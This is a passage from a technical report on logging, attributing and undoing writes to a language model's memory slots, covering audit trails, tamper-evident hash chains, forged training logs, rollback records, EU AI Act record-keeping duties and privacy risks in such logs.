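The method covers attention heads, with some preliminary work on other components, but the same formula could apply to a single memory slot. Only examples that read the slot could get a nonzero score, because the gradient with respect to the slot's value is zero for all others. For an n-gram table, an operator who still has the pretraining texts could find those examples by hashing the texts again, even though no write log covers pretraining.

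The list would usually be too long to be useful without the scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made about 2 × 10¹⁵ reads from 770 million slots during pretraining, or 2.8 million per slot on average. Slots for rare phrases would have far fewer reads. The scores would leave out anything an example taught the model through its other weights.

### The library's date, with and without a log

Suppose the Harrow Street library opened in 1921, and document 20418, the source of batch 731, contains a misprint. A user asks for the date and the model replies "1911". Since its release, the model has learned 1,000 facts by sparse memory finetuning, which changed 500 of its million slots for each fact.

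The write log identifies exactly which batches changed the slots behind the answer, but the list may be long. If the question and answer contain 20 tokens and the model reads 128 different slots for each, it reads 2,560 slots in total. If reads and writes were spread evenly, about 700 of the 1,000 batches would have changed at least one of those slots. Counting only the slots read at the last token before the answer would cut the list to about 60, but it might miss a write that acted through an earlier token. The real list is probably shorter, because the program chooses slots that unrelated text seldom reads. The log does not record how much each batch affected the answer.

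Attribution could rank document 20418 first and estimate how far the probability of "1911" would fall without it. The estimate should be fairly reliable if the updates since release form a short run with a low learning rate, but the log already covers those updates. If the error came from a page in the pretraining data, the log would have no entry for it, but attribution could still help. However, the evidence that attribution scores predict the effect of removing a document is much weaker for long pretraining runs.

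### Combining the log with attribution

An operator could use the log to find candidates and then measure their effects. The procedure proposed below assumes that the dense weights have stayed frozen since release. None of the works cited here tested it as a whole.

1. **Check whether the writes matter.** Put the released table back in a copy of the model and ask the question again. If the answer is still "1911", the model doesn't need any later write to produce it.
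2. **Find the slots read.** Rerun the model version that gave the answer and record the slots it reads at each token. For an n-gram table, compute them from the text.
3. **Look up the writes.** Search the log for every batch that changed one of those slots.
4. **Rank the candidates.** Choose a measurement f, such as the log odds of "1911", and compute its gradient for each slot with one backward pass. If a write changed slot i by δᵢ, subtracting that write should change f by about −Σᵢ ∇f(vᵢ)·δᵢ.
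5. **Test the leading candidates.** Subtract one write at a time, ask the question again, and record how f changes.

Step 4 is a form of attribution that uses the recorded change, which other methods have to estimate. It requires only small inner products for each candidate, so ranking 700 batches would take little more work than answering the question once. Step 5 resembles Cai and colleagues' test of EngramEdit, in which disabling a fact's own updates usually removed the model's preference for the edited answer. In an additive memory such as Kathleen's notebook, erasing each entry in turn can identify the source without the ranking.

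If a batch contains several unrelated documents, the operator can return to the checkpoint from before the batch and compute each document's share of the change the batch caused. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that such estimates are most accurate when little training follows that training step.

The log also lets the operator search by date. By putting back old values in reverse order, the operator can recover the table as it was after any write and ask the model the question again. If the answer changed to "1911" only once, a binary search can find the write that changed it among 1,000 in about ten trials. This test needs no approximation because it uses states the model passed through. But the write it finds may have added only the last small part of the effect.

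### Where the procedure can fail

Two batches may each be enough to produce the answer, perhaps because two documents copied the same misprint. Subtracting either one would then change nothing, so testing batches one at a time would miss both. Testing pairs quickly becomes impractical, since 700 candidates form 244,650 pairs. The operator could instead subtract all the candidates and add each one back on its own, which would show that either batch can produce the answer by itself. This could still miss cases where two batches produce the answer only together.

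Later writes may also depend on earlier ones. Step 5 holds every later write fixed, so it measures only a write's direct effect in the current table. To find out what would have happened without the document, the operator still has to replay the affected steps. In a model with several memory layers, subtracting a write can also change which slots the higher layers read, so a write missing from the original list may begin to affect the output.

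The procedure can't trace what an update taught the model through its dense weights. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, show how a gradient step on one token changes the prediction of another. Part of the effect passes through the readout, the matrix that turns a hidden state into scores for all tokens, so two texts can affect each other even if they share few words. They tested this by using estimated effects to match questions with their translations. Including the readout's contribution raised accuracy from 49 to 63 percent on one set of questions and from 45 to 60 percent on another.

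Ren and colleagues also distinguish sudden forgetting, caused by a few conflicting updates, from slow forgetting, in which many weak effects add up. If a developer trained the dense weights along with the slots, a correct date could disappear slowly, through many updates that each had only a tiny effect. Undoing any one of them would not bring the date back.

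## Organisational audit records: approval, tampering and legal duties

A write log can show that batch 731 changed 500 slots. If the batch contained a misprint, a reviewer will also want to know who accepted the source document, whether anyone tested the model before release, and whether someone has altered the log since. Companies already keep records that answer these questions for other software, and researchers have begun to adapt them to language models.

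### Approvals and training runs in one record

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions. In their example, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product, and the bank has to find out which model version and settings were live at the time and who had approved them. Without an audit trail, its staff may have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

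In the proposed design, training software records when a run starts, saves a checkpoint or finishes an evaluation, and serving software records deployments and settings changes. Staff enter three types of decision: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, which are formal statements about matters such as a dataset's licence. Each entry includes the decision's owner, the reason for it, the models or datasets it covers, any conditions, and links to supporting documents. The table uses invented entries to show how the library update might appear.

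| Event | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset registered | Batch 731, from source document 20418, with checksum |
| Approval | M. Okafor accepts the batch for training |
| Finetuning finished | Checkpoint 731, with settings and training error |
| Evaluation | 19 of 20 questions about the library correct; general score unchanged |
| Approval | R. Lindqvist accepts the checkpoint for 5 percent of users |
| Deployment completed | Checkpoint 731 live, 1 December 2026, 16:40 UTC |

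All events use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can retrieve the full history of any one of them. An organisation can also enforce the order of events, for example by requiring an approval before every deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that collects these events from common training and serving tools. They did not study how auditors use such records, which they leave for future work. They also caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so it couldn't show that the library batch produced a particular wrong answer.

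### A registry for DeepSeek-V4 models

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a registry the institute built for its own versions of two DeepSeek-V4 models. The institute trained these versions to solve planning problems such as scheduling and choosing warehouse sites. The work had five stages: continued pretraining, supervised finetuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment, and evaluation.

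At the end of each stage, the software writes a manifest, a file that lists the actual file paths, the main settings and the links to earlier stages. One copy stays beside the stage's output and another goes into a central registry, so the history of the weights can still be read if the registry is unavailable. The manifest identifies the model, because a service's name and network address can stay the same when its weights change.

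Each link between stages has a confidence label. The strongest label means a stage read the previous stage's manifest. A weaker label means file paths in two separate records match, for example because finetuning loaded a checkpoint from the place where pretraining had saved one. A third label marks missing links. Staff can register older runs, and the labels show how much of a run's history is certain. A write log with some reconstructed entries could use similar labels.

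Matching paths are fairly weak evidence, since someone may have replaced the file at that path. The links also depend on staff using the system consistently. If nobody supplies the deployment manifest, an evaluation still runs, but the institute can't automatically trace the score to specific weights. The registry's description doesn't cover approvals or protection against tampering, which are central to the design by Ojewale and colleagues.

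### What a slot-level entry would add

An audit trail or registry of this kind works with whole datasets and checkpoints. Suppose a checkpoint contains 1,000 new facts and a reviewer finds the error in document 20418. The audit trail could identify every checkpoint that used the document and the person who approved it. To remove the error, however, the operator would have to either retrain the model or restore a checkpoint from before the training run and lose the other 999 facts. A slot-level entry would narrow the search to 500 slots and provide their old values, although later writes might still complicate removal.

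Slot-level entries would also record changes made between checkpoints. If an operator wrote new values directly into a live table, the manifest stored with the saved weights would still describe the earlier version. Two users could then get different answers from models that the registry listed as the same.

### What a hash chain can expose

The log is only useful as evidence if people can tell whether someone has changed it. Ojewale and colleagues' library links the entries with SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

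hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A toy hash chain computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the new entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 1, the entries 40, 25 and 60 give the hashes 43, 53 and 17. If someone later changes the first entry to 41, the hashes become 44, 56 and 26. An auditor who recalculates them will see that they don't match the stored hashes.

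A person who controls the whole file can change an old entry and recalculate every later hash, which leaves a valid hash chain. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can detect a shortened log by recalculating the chain, but this works only if the auditor knows the latest hash from another source. The operator should therefore send recent hashes to an outside party, such as the external timestamping services Ojewale and colleagues mention.

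The operator could protect the table in a similar way with a Merkle tree, in which each slot has its own hash, each pair of hashes is combined into another hash, and so on up to a single root. A table of 1,048,576 slots needs 20 levels above the slots. After a write to 500 slots, the program would recalculate at most 10,500 short hashes instead of rehashing the whole table. If every log entry included the new root, an auditor could check that applying the logged changes in order to the released table produces the table now in service. A write missing from the log would normally cause a mismatch.

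A hash can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the operator trained on one document and logged another, the hash chain would preserve the false entry. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the same weakness in certificates for model checkpoints. A matching hash confirms that a file is the certified one, but not that the stated procedure produced it, because developers usually can't reproduce training bit for bit.

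The program that changes the model usually also writes the log. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that such a program could leave out operations, reorder them or misdescribe them. In their system, REBOUND, a monitor isolated from the application authorises and records every change to the protected data. A hardware counter that can only go up prevents an attacker from passing off an old state as the current one. A similar monitor for a memory table could confirm which slots changed, when, and at whose request, but it would also have to oversee the training step to confirm which text caused the change.

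### Why weights can't prove which data was used

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an operator can't use a model's weights to prove that it removed a user's document, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. A training step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch, and many batches have almost the same average. In the earlier example with a single slot, write A moved the value halfway from 0 to 10. A batch with targets of 8 and 12 would leave the slot at 5, and so would a batch with targets of 9 and 11.

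Training logs have the same problem. In a scheme called proof of learning, a developer saves checkpoints, batches and settings, and a verifier recomputes the training steps. The verifier accepts a step if the result is close enough to the saved checkpoint, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest developer can use this tolerance to replace each logged batch that contained an unwanted example with one that didn't. Thudi and colleagues find a replacement by drawing random batches from the other data and keeping the one that best reproduces the original update. The forged log then supports the claim that training never used the example, though the model is unchanged. Thudi and colleagues report that such forgeries are possible with standard models and datasets.

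Forgery becomes easier when a verifier has to tolerate more difference. It would be easier with Delta N-gram, whose patches vary with the hardware, than with Abdullah X's exact replay, where the replacement document has to reproduce every bit. In a slot-based model, the replacement must also change the same slots. But a copy of the same document under a different identifier would meet all these conditions. If another website had copied the misprint about the library, an operator could log that website's page in place of document 20418.

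A hash chain helps detect changes made to a record after it was logged. If entry 731 had included a fingerprint of the batch, and the operator had sent the entry's hash to an outside party on the day of the write, replacing the batch after a removal request would break the chain. The chain can't detect that an operator logged the wrong batch from the beginning.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the operator used a particular procedure. The auditor needs to know that the procedure would remove the data if done correctly, and needs evidence that the operator did it correctly. They suggest providing this evidence through verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that it ran a given program. Abdullah X accepts this limit and claims only that a replay matches a declared procedure, not that anyone can tell from the weights which data the model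 has seen.

The counterfactual model remains a good standard for testing whether a removal method works, because a researcher who does both training runs knows what data each one used. An auditor who has only the finished weights doesn't know what data the model was trained on.

### Recording an undo as a new event

Software teams often undo a faulty release by overwriting it with an earlier version. Burke and colleagues object that this can erase the evidence of both the faulty release and its removal. In REBOUND, a rollback instead adds a new version to the end of the record, containing the earlier version's content and a pointer to that version.

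If the operator removes batch 731 after step 1,200, entry 731 should stay in the log, and a new entry should record which slots the removal changed, their values before and after, the method, the reason and the approver. The method matters because restoring, subtracting and replaying can produce different values. Without the new entry, an auditor who applied all the logged changes would get a different table from the one in service.

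REBOUND records each operation twice, when it begins and when it is complete. A system for slots could do the same. If a server failed after restoring 300 of the 500 slots, the log would contain a start record but no completion record, and the operator would know that the table was only partly restored.

REBOUND also has a tombstone entry, which marks a version that nobody may restore. This would be especially useful for removed data, because every copy of the table saved between steps 731 and 1,200 still contains the batch's influence. If the operator went back to step 1,000 because of an unrelated fault, the misprint would return. If those copies had tombstones, the operator would have to choose a state from before step 731 or build a clean one by repeating the removal.

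Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases, not on models. It lengthened simple builds by less than a second and complex ones by less than 5 percent. That delay would hardly matter for a memory that receives a daily batch of new facts, but one that changes at every token would need something much faster.

### Four checks before release

A reviewer could run four tests from *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) before approving a write. *Transfiver* proposes an assistant whose entire memory of its interactions is a state that users can inspect and edit. In the table, S is the state, Edit(S, i, q) replaces the content of item i with q, g(S, x) is the model's answer to x, d is a measure of distance, and L is the list of scores from which the model chooses its output.

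| Test | Quantity | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target change? | Probability that g(Edit(S, i, q), x) = q, for questions x about item i | 1 |
| Did unrelated outputs stay the same? | Average of d(g(Edit(S, i, q), x), g(S, x)), for other questions x | 0 |
| Does undoing restore the state? | d(Undo(Edit(S, i, q)), S) | 0 |
| Do the logged contributions explain the output? | ‖L − ΣLᵢ‖, where Lᵢ is the contribution logged for item i | 0 |

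The reviewer can test the target by asking the question about the library in several ways. For unrelated outputs, the test result depends on which questions the reviewer picks. In the EngramEdit tests, errors were far more common on prompts that made the model read an updated n-gram, so a reviewer who used the read sets to choose prompts would find side effects much faster than one who chose at random.

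Undoing a write to a table immediately is easy, because the log has the old values and nothing has changed since. Park and colleagues prove that an exact restoration also restores the model's future behaviour if the other parameters are fixed and no information from past interactions exists outside the saved state. An optimizer's running averages or a server's stale copy of some rows would violate the second condition. The reviewer can check for these by loading the saved state into a fresh process and seeing whether it behaves the same way. An immediate undo doesn't show what will happen if the operator undoes the write after hundreds of others. To test that, the reviewer could apply a trial sequence of writes, undo the first, and compare the table with one built from the same sequence without that write.

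The fourth test suits only some models. Park and colleagues' small test model passes automatically because it computes its output scores by adding up the contributions of its slots. In a large language model, as in TANSAR, the later layers prevent the contributions from adding up to the output scores, but a reviewer can still check that the contributions add up to the output of the memory layer.

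Park and colleagues also compared two ways of dealing with outdated information, using 44 cases from recorded conversations in which a user had replaced an earlier statement. Leaving the old entry out of a single prompt worked for that answer, but the entry came back on the next turn in 31 cases. When they retracted it in the stored state, it never came back. Mistral-7B, one of the three language models they tried, gave 29 correct answers on the next turn with retraction and 19 without. These entries were text, not vectors, but a reviewer of a memory table should also repeat the target test in a new session, in case the operator has only filtered the first answer.

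In another test, the researchers withdrew all of one context's items from a small trained model. In every run that had kept the contexts separate, the model answered from the other context instead of indicating that it had no support for an answer. A model might similarly give some other date after the library's date is removed, so the reviewer should check what replaces the removed answer.

### Legal duties in the European Union

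Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a "substantial modification" of the system, and must support monitoring both by the provider after sale and by the organisation using the system.

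The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were behind schedule. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The current dates, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, are:

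- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety rules

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

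A write log could help a provider show that its updates followed such a plan. For example, the plan might allow changes only to slot values, limit each batch to 500 slots and permit only approved sources, and the log would provide evidence on each point. It wouldn't show that the effects were small, because changing a few hundred slots can be enough to alter an important answer.

Article 12 does not require a log of changes to individual parameters or slots. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and suggests unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, which a checkpoint-level audit trail would include. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient, but it focuses on how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. An operator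 would therefore keep slot-level records mainly for its own purposes, or to support a claim about planned changes.

### Personal data in the log

A log detailed enough to undo a write may contain the information that someone wants removed. If a user asks an assistant to forget their doctor's name, the log may still contain the original sentence. It may also contain the recorded change to the slots, and anyone who adds that change back to the table could recover the name.

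Old values in later entries can also preserve traces of a deleted write. In the single-slot example, write A left the value 5 in the slot, so the entry for write B lists 5 as the old value. Deleting A's entry wouldn't remove that number from B's. After replaying B without A, the operator would also have to replace the values stored in B's entry.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising personal content and preferring metadata to raw text. This conflicts with replaying, which requires the text. A reasonable compromise is to put only fingerprints in the permanent chain and store the texts and slot values separately, under stricter access controls. The operator can then delete the contents behind an entry without breaking the chain, and record the deletion as a new event.

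The hash of a short text can still reveal the text. Someone who suspects that a sentence has the form "My doctor's name is Dr. …" can hash it with every common surname and compare the results with the stored hash. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each text before hashing it, and can delete the number when the user asks for removal.

For an n-gram table, even a list of slot addresses reveals information, because anyone who knows the hash functions can compute the rows for a suspected phrase and search the log for them. If all the rows appear, someone almost certainly wrote to that phrase. The rows depend on the trigger and not the answer, so they would show that a user had mentioned a doctor but not which doctor.

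Many systems replace names with pseudonymous identifiers, such as "user 5081". Staff who read the log then don't see whose data it contains, but the operator can still find all of a user's writes by using a separate list that links identifiers to people. As long as that list exists, EU data protection law treats the operator's records as personal data. Deleting a user's entry from the list makes identification harder, but the dates, phrases and slot values may still identify them. It also prevents the operator from finding that user's writes again, so the operator has to remove the user's data from the model first.

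After a removal, Abdullah X's replay log still contains the identifiers of the removed examples, which mark where the dummy texts are. Abdullah X does not settle whether such a removal would satisfy a legal request for erasure.
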